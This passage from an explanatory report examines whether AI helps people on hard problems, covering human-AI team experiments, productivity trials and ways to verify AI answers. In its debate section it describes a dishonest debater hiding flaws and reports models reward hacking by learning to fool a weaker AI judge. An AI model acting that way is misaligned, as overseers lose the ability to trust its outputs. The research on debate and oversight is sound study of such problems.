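The deadline, D, must depend on when the answer is needed, not on how long the solver is willing to work. The team may include anyone whom someone would actually hire and who can learn enough before the deadline, and T must include any work they have to do in sequence. If spending money could still bring T below D and someone is willing to pay, the problem is expensive rather than impossible. The table applies the test to unaided people, with r set at 50 percent.

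| Problem | Deadline | Beyond unaided people? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Bun in another language | None | No |
| Rewrite Bun in another language | Two weeks | Almost certainly, since training and coordinating enough programmers would take longer |
| Find the attack on HAWK | Before companies adopt it | Unclear, because two years of review had missed it |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | The end of a 40-year career | Probably, with a chance of about 31 percent at the earlier pace |
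| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | A thousand years | Probably not |

Many problems in pure mathematics have no natural deadline. Stating the chance that people will solve such a problem in a given year, for example about 1 percent, is more informative than saying they can or cannot solve it.

The same deadline has to apply to people and to AI. Neither people nor Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis by the end of August 2026, so with that deadline it was not a counterexample to the inclusion claim. By the end of November, a person working with AI could prove it, but people without AI almost certainly could not.

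## When does AI help people on problems that are hard for both?

AI can make slow work fast enough to be useful, but in many experiments, people with an AI assistant have done worse than the assistant would have done alone. How well a person and an AI do together depends on how often they fail on the same problems, and on what the person does when they disagree.

### How much two solvers cover

Suppose a person can solve 40 percent of a set of problems and an AI can solve 60 percent. To find the share that at least one of them can solve, add the two figures and subtract the share that both can solve, since the sum counts those problems twice. The answer, in percent, depends on the overlap:

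| How the successes overlap | Both | Only the person | Only the AI | Neither | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's all lie inside the AI's | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Independent | 24 | 16 | 36 | 24 | 76 |
| No overlap | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

If the strict inclusion claim is true, the top row applies and the person adds nothing to what the AI can solve. Real human-AI pairs often fall between the top two rows, because people and AI tend to find the same problems hard. On the Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.8 percent right and a person could solve about 29 percent of the rest, so at least one of them would solve about 92 percent of all the puzzles. If their failures were unrelated, that figure would be about 95 percent.

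These totals assume that someone always knows which answer to keep. In the independent case, exactly one of the two is right on 52 percent of the problems. If the person picks the right answer in these cases with probability s, and keeps every answer that they and the AI agree on, they solve 24 + 52s percent of the problems. Choosing by coin toss gives 50 percent, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person has to choose correctly more than 36/52, or about 69 percent, of the time. They can choose wrongly by rejecting the AI's right answer or by giving up their own right answer for the AI's wrong one.

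The model also leaves out cooperation. For example, a historian may know whom a family nickname refers to but be unable to read the Ottoman letter it appears in, while an AI may be able to translate the letter but not know whose nickname it is. Together they might identify the letter's author, which neither could do alone. People and AI working together can therefore solve more problems than the table's last column allows.

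Researchers measure the benefit of AI help in two ways. They compare the pair's success rate either with the person's rate alone or with the better of the person's and the AI's separate rates. If the person alone solves 40 percent of the problems and the AI alone solves 60 percent, a pair that solves 50 percent does 10 points better than the person but 10 points worse than the AI. Complementarity means that the pair does better than either could alone. Comparing the pair with the better of the two is right for anyone free to hand the job to the AI. The gain over the person alone matters more when a person has to stay involved for legal or safety reasons.

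### What the average experiment found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed, and together the experiments gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary.

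On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But people with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The average conceals a large difference. When people were stronger than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Two tasks with the same AI accuracy show the contrast:

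| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. The overlap model gives a rough estimate of the difference. If people and AI made their mistakes independently, people chose the right answer in about 60 percent of their disagreements with the AI over reviews and about 86 percent over birds. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69 percent of the disagreements over reviews.

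The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a loss in performance when choosing among fixed options, but seemed to show a small gain when creating something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. A successor review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 they had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

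Almost entirely different studies, with much more capable AI, gave the same pattern. The agents may have made undetected mistakes, though, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models much less capable than those of late 2026.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This makes sense because a person who handles only the parts they do better has fewer chances to overrule a correct AI. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. Such experiments were rare before 2023, and only three in the earlier review assigned parts of the task in advance.

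Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the 2024 review leaves out tasks that people or AI can do only with the other's help. This is a serious gap in these averages for problems that are hard for both, because the omitted tasks are the ones where cooperation would matter most.

### Correcting each other's mistakes

A person and an AI can beat the AI alone only if they fix more of its mistakes than they introduce. In symbols, they need

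P(AI wrong, final answer right) > P(AI right, final answer wrong),

and the same must hold with the person in place of the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build their theory of complementarity on such conditions. Overall accuracy is not enough to satisfy them. A rule such as "always trust the more accurate one" never beats the better of the two, because it simply copies that one's answers. Someone has to recognise individual mistakes.

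In seven medical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which users may stop correcting an AI that is much more accurate than they are, even when they could have corrected its mistakes. This is another possible explanation for the losses in the hotel-review task. Poor judges could fail by overruling a good AI too often or by not overruling it when they should, and each problem would need a different remedy.

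Conversation may make mistakes easier to correct. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o got 71 percent and Llama-3.1-8B got 39 percent. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, so even an AI weaker than its users helped them.

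People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. The gain was largest on the hardest questions, though people had more room to improve on those. People switched from a wrong answer to a right one two to three times as often as the reverse. The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had worked with it more effectively, but were no better at solving problems by themselves.

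Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a recommendation and an explanation from an AI but could not reply. On every question where the AI was wrong, these people did worse than people working alone. They got 21 to 38 percent of the gain they would have got by always choosing the better of the two answers. People gained more in the experiment that allowed conversation, but the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain all of the difference.

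An AI can also make its mistakes easier to spot by being less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of several AI systems that were each right 66 percent of the time but differed in how likely they were to give a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. When this probability was 10 percentage points higher, a person and an AI working together gained about two points more over the better of the two alone. In the 2024 review, merely showing people the AI's confidence made no clear difference on average, as one would expect if many of those systems were about as confident in their mistakes as in their right answers.

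### A wrong answer that reads well

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested what happens when people use AI on a problem it cannot handle. Their subjects were 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and the AI was GPT-4, the most capable model available in June 2023. They call the boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because AI may be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a person.

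About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks inside the frontier, mostly to do with developing a new product. With AI they completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better work. The others had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews, which the researchers had chosen because it lay outside GPT-4's abilities. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives these results for that problem:

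| | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and advice on prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rated coherence of the answer | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI finished sooner and wrote more coherent answers, but their answers were more often wrong. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, AI must have led at least 13 in every 100 consultants to miss a right answer they would have found alone. The number is higher if AI also helped some consultants who would otherwise have failed. Advice on prompting seems to have lowered the share of right answers from 71 to 60 percent, but with about 120 people in each group, that difference could be chance.

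The experiment used a single problem, which the researchers chose so that the AI would fail, and a model from late 2026 might well solve it. It shows that experienced professionals may not notice when AI misleads them, even in their own line of work, but it can't show how often this happens. That is a particular concern with problems that are hard for both people and AI, where the AI is likely to be wrong and the person has little to check it against.

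### Timing programmers

Several studies have measured speed instead of accuracy. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed 16 programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to save 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent.

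The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer, and the tools dated from early 2025. The programmers' misjudgement may be the more lasting result, because many claims about AI's effect on productivity come from asking people how much time it saves them.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who had returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown. METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some programmers also ran several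 AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Holding back tasks from a trial can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer holds back the tenth task, the trial will show no time savings. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

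METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November in which everyone had the same task, so nobody could keep tasks out of the study. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The pilot also used only one task, and that task had a clear numerical score, which is the kind of work AI does best.

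An accidental experiment in ordinary work had a different result. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and many programmers had to go back to an older model. Pipeline Mag's AI-generated summary, *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), reports that Yining Hua of Harvard found the amount of code they got accepted into their projects barely changed. Adopting a coding agent had made a much bigger difference than upgrading it.

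Both findings could be right. Accepted code is a crude measure, since it counts trivial and difficult fixes alike. But programmers also have to decide what to build and wait for colleagues to review their code, and a better model may not speed up those steps.

### The work that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law, which limits how much time extra people can save, applies to faster tools as well. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

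1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI does 80 percent of a 100-hour project ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to eight, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster overall. An AI that did its share a hundred times faster would raise this only to 4.8, and no AI could raise it above five without taking on more of the work.

Amdahl's law matters a great deal in scientific research, which combines many kinds of work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions and estimates how much AI could speed up discovery. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gives the main figures in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). With the AI of late 2026 and full adoption, AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of research hours. Anthropic assumed that $6 of AI work could replace an hour of a scientist's time worth $95, a ratio of about one to sixteen.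 With these numbers, Amdahl's law gives overall gains of about 1.3 to 2 times. Anthropic's own estimates are similar, from 1.35 times in the arts and 1.41 in chemistry to 1.96 in computer science and 2.02 in statistics.

The estimates for future AI depend much more on the model. If AI did everything except hands-on work, Anthropic estimates that output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as statistics and economics, but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where about 40 percent of the hours are hands-on. Amdahl's law alone would limit the rise in laboratory sciences to 2.5 times. Anthropic's estimate may be higher because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, while scientists could do more analysis for each experiment. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), notes that Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts, and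 that a language model, rather than a test, scored how well AI could do each task.

The usage data are firmer, but less encouraging for hard problems. *AI for Scientific Discovery* (Business Science Daily, 2026) points out that scientists use AI most where it already does well, not on the problems they call hardest. The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey considered generating ideas and collecting data the most important uses for AI. Collecting data takes 28.6 percent of their working time but made up only 11.5 percent of conversations with Claude.

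Other companies' studies suggest that work is already piling up at the steps AI doesn't speed up. *AI in Science*, a Google study (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, and that they needed ways to check what AI produces. Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would make a scientist about 1.2 times as productive, if the scientists' estimate is more accurate than the programmers' was. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests.

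Research on AI itself seems to have sped up more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

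A twofold gain is less than one might expect from some of Anthropic's other figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers' total output had more than doubled, though some colleagues disagree. Under Amdahl's law, coding eight times faster would double a researcher's output only if coding had taken up 57 percent of their working time.

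### What help is worth on each kind of problem

The value of AI help is the difference it makes to the result, minus the resources spent running the AI and checking its work. This value varies with whether people, AI, both, or neither can solve the problem alone.

When a person and an AI can each solve a problem, the person would have found the answer anyway, so the AI's help is worth the time or money it saves. The savings can be negative, as they were for the programmers in early 2025.

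When only the AI can solve a problem, its help is worth as much as its answer. A person who makes the final decision may lose some of that value. On the hotel reviews, people's accuracy would have risen by 18 points if they had always used the AI's answer, but it rose by only 14.

If only the person can solve a problem, the AI's answer to the whole problem will mislead anyone who believes it, as it did some of the consultants. AI can still save time on parts of the work, such as searching for sources or running calculations, but by Amdahl's law it can't save more time than those parts would have taken without it.

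When neither a person nor an AI can solve a problem alone, the person has no right answer that the AI could replace with a wrong one. A failed attempt therefore wastes only money and time, as long as someone can tell that it failed. If each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 5 percent chance of success, a solution costs $20,000 on average, so trying is worthwhile if the answer is worth more than that. The chance of success is hard to estimate, because most experiments have tested people and AI on problems that at least one of them could often solve.

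People rarely know in advance which of these cases they are in. A team that regularly faces similar problems could find out by having people and AI separately attempt a sample and counting how many problems fall into each group. If there are hardly any that only people solved, the team can rely on the AI. If there are many, it needs someone who can judge between conflicting answers.

The value of AI's help on a slow problem depends on whether there is a deadline. Without one, the help is worth the labour it saves, and it may also make the work worth starting. In a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, respondents estimated that 27 percent of their AI-assisted work would not otherwise have been done (Anthropic, 2025). With a deadline, a modest speed-up may secure the full value of the answer or none of it, depending on whether the work finishes in time. Suppose a chemistry project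 and a computer science project would each take ten years without AI, and both answers lose their value after six. By Anthropic's estimates for the AI of late 2026, the chemists would finish in about seven years, too late to use the result, and the computer scientists in about five.

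## Can people use a solution they could not have found?

When only an AI can solve a problem, someone still has to decide whether to trust its answer. Checking the answer can be easy even for a person who could never have found it. For example, a person can find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 by dividing 8,051 by each prime, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first division that leaves no remainder is the 23rd, by 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a single multiplication.

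The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product in a practical amount of time. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP likewise has evidence that is quick to check.

Other answers are much harder to check. Anyone patient can confirm that an arrangement of 2,112 tiles solves the Olympiad puzzle, but the arrangement is no evidence that 2,111 tiles are too few. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a move in the board game Go recommended by a very strong program, which only a player of about the same strength can judge directly.

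### Questioning an untrusted solver

A checker can sometimes learn more by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and an AI with a camera claims that one is red and the other green. The person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The AI can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they cannot see the difference.

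In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, an honest solver must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no solver, however clever, can convince the checker of a false one except by great luck.

A method from around 1990 does the same for enormous sums. A small example is the sum of 2x + 3xy + y over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. Suppose an AI claims that the total is 10.

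1. The checker asks for the total as a formula in x alone, with the two values of y already added together. The true formula is 7x + 1, which gives 1 and 8 when x is 0 and 1, making 9. To make 10, the AI has to give a false formula, such as 8x + 1.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The AI's formula gives 41, so the AI now has to defend the claim that the values for x = 5 add up to 41. They really add up to 36.
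3. The checker asks for the original formula at x = 5, as a formula in y. The truth is 16y + 10, but the AI needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41, such as 15y + 13.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out the original formula once, at x = 5 and y = 7. The result is 122, but the AI's formula gives 118, which exposes the lie.

Two different straight lines cross at most once. This liar would have gone undetected only if the checker had picked 0 for x or 3 for y, and a checker who picks from a million numbers will almost never do that. With 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker would need only 100 rounds of questions.

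Such sums matter because one can turn a logical formula into arithmetic, with 1 for "true", 0 for "false" and multiplication for "and". The sum then counts the ways to make the formula true. An AI can therefore convince a checker that a formula has no such ways, although nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such formula.

Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which an interactive proof can convince a checker working in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP and perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves. The checker's questions have to be random, because a solver that could predict them could prepare consistent false answers, and the conversation could then prove no more than a written proof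 could.

So a checker can be far weaker than the solver and still detect its false claims. But the theorem covers only problems with an exact mathematical form, and few questions in medicine or politics have one.

### Two AI systems and a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to extend the idea to ordinary questions. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

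Suppose one system claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. It then has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures must be wrong. An opposing system points to a wrong one, the first system splits that half again, and after at most 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the figures add up and test that one number. A debate about holidays could work similarly, without the traveller having to compare every destination. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks.

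If both debaters play perfectly, a judge working in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE through debate. With real debaters and human judges, debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues acknowledge is an empirical question. A dishonest debater might build an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes progress on this problem, but only in theory.

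Experiments with people have had modest results. Several studies compare debate with advice from a single AI, including *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technical developments. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Talking to a single AI, which argued for an answer that might be wrong, made no clear difference.

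Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make people reliable judges. Their accuracy was 57.6 percent, which, with only about 90 people in that part of the experiment, is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate helped only some of them.

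Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess answers to programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique, so a long debate may be unnecessary. They tested only subjects where a computer can mark the answers.

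Debate may be more useful in training. A model trained on a weaker AI judge's marks can learn to fool the judge, so that its marks rise while its answers get worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a critic largely prevented this in a Google model trained on mathematics problems. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. They had to limit how much the critic could write, because otherwise it won by writing more.

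### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians have a much more reliable way to check answers to some questions. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof, or whether anyone could have found it without help. Lean can have bugs, and developers fixed a serious one in 2026, but the larger risk is that the theorem Lean checked is not the one people had in mind.

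Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a simple example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, because it makes the statement false and no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass and people may think it establishes more than it does.

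Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a lesser result from the paper.

Reading the theorem's statement can be a lot of work too. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. Buzzard needed to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

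A correct theorem may also leave mathematicians without the understanding they wanted. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher discusses an OpenAI proof that starts where the researcher's own paper left off. The researcher might check the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would think of the approach or what else it could prove. People can use the result without knowing this, but they may have to work out the idea behind it before they can apply that idea to the next problem.

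### Five physicists and a theorem that was too weak

Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI produced such a proof, solving half of a Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof. One member was Arthur Jaffe, who with Edward Witten had written a standard description of the problem.

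The proof came with a Lean version, so the committee did not have to check every step. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof relied, something Lean cannot check.

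The committee's check took about a month, far less than the decades people had spent on the problem. It was quick partly because the committee checked the Lean version first and left the written proof for later. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the written proof's length as 1,147 pages. But five experts with the right knowledge are hard to find. On November 25 the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, because it did not think it should set its own policy on delaying results.

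### An attack too slow to use

In November 2026, Anthropic's researchers privately shared AI-generated results about lattice cryptography, a family of ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack. Rumours and alarming headlines followed, but Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any cipher in use.

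The attack is quasi-polynomial, which roughly means the number of steps grows as n raised to the power c × log n, where n measures the size of each component of the cipher and c is a factor that theorists often ignore. The current US standards use n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1 and 2¹⁰²⁴ steps if c were 16. The theorem about how fast the work grows would hold in both cases, but only the first attack would be a serious threat.

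The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from practical. The new attack's advantage also appears when components get larger, while the standards gain security by adding more components. The panel therefore recommended continuing the move to these ciphers, at the highest security level each application can support, though it expected the attack to improve.

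The panel published this assessment two weeks after several of its members received the results. The panel used AI models to help estimate the cost, so the assessment was not an unaided human check, but the margin is so wide that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

Checking that a cipher is safe is much harder than checking that an attack works. People can run a practical attack and see whether it recovers the message, but no test can rule out every future attack. Anthropic's researchers reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice ciphers. How reassuring this is depends on how hard they looked, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to publish what they had tried and how much effort they had put in.

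### Advice that nobody can check in time

Many important questions have no check as quick and conclusive as multiplying 83 by 97. If a city follows an AI's advice on road pricing and traffic falls, nobody can observe what would have happened to traffic otherwise, and residents may disagree about whether less traffic was worth the charge. When an AI recommends a research direction, it may take years to find out whether the recommendation was right, and in the TASTE study even experts often disagreed about which proposals were better.

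It is hard to find out whether such advice is good even on average. Suppose 10 percent of research directions succeed without AI advice and 15 percent succeed with it. That improvement would be valuable, but to detect it reliably, researchers would have to follow about 700 directions chosen with AI advice and another 700 chosen without it.

Google's September 2026 survey of scientists suggests that checking is already a constraint on research. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying AI output, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation. If a laboratory thinks of 20 hypotheses a month with AI's help but can test only 10, its backlog grows by 10 a month. More hypotheses then help only if someone can pick out the better ones, and that kind of judgment is hard to check.

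The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. This may be because the results are easier to verify, or because AI models trained on existing papers steer people towards familiar ideas. These reports are the scientists' own impressions, which may be as unreliable as the programmers' estimates of how much time AI saved them.

### How much a check is worth

A check matters most when the AI is usually wrong, as it is on very hard problems. The table assumes that the check accepts every right answer and some wrong ones.

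| AI answers that are right | Wrong answers that pass the check | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | All (no check) | 95% |
| 95% | 20% | 99% |
| 5% | All (no check) | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% |

People can do fairly well on the easier problems without a check. On the hard ones, even a check that catches 80% of wrong answers leaves them with mostly wrong answers, so they need something close to a proof checker.

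The cost of checking also matters. If each attempt costs $1,000 and 5 percent succeed, a solution costs $20,000 on average. An automatic check at $50 per attempt raises that to $21,000. If an expert has to spend $5,000 worth of time checking each attempt, the average rises to $120,000, most of which is spent on checking wrong answers.

A good track record can sometimes replace checking an answer directly. Nobody can verify tomorrow's weather forecast today, but people can reasonably rely on it because forecasters have made thousands of similar forecasts and soon learned how accurate they were. An AI could earn trust the same way where similar cases come up often and the results arrive quickly. Earning trust this way will be much harder for a decision that a government makes once in a generation. For such decisions, AI is more useful for the parts of the work that people can check, such as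 finding evidence and testing calculations.
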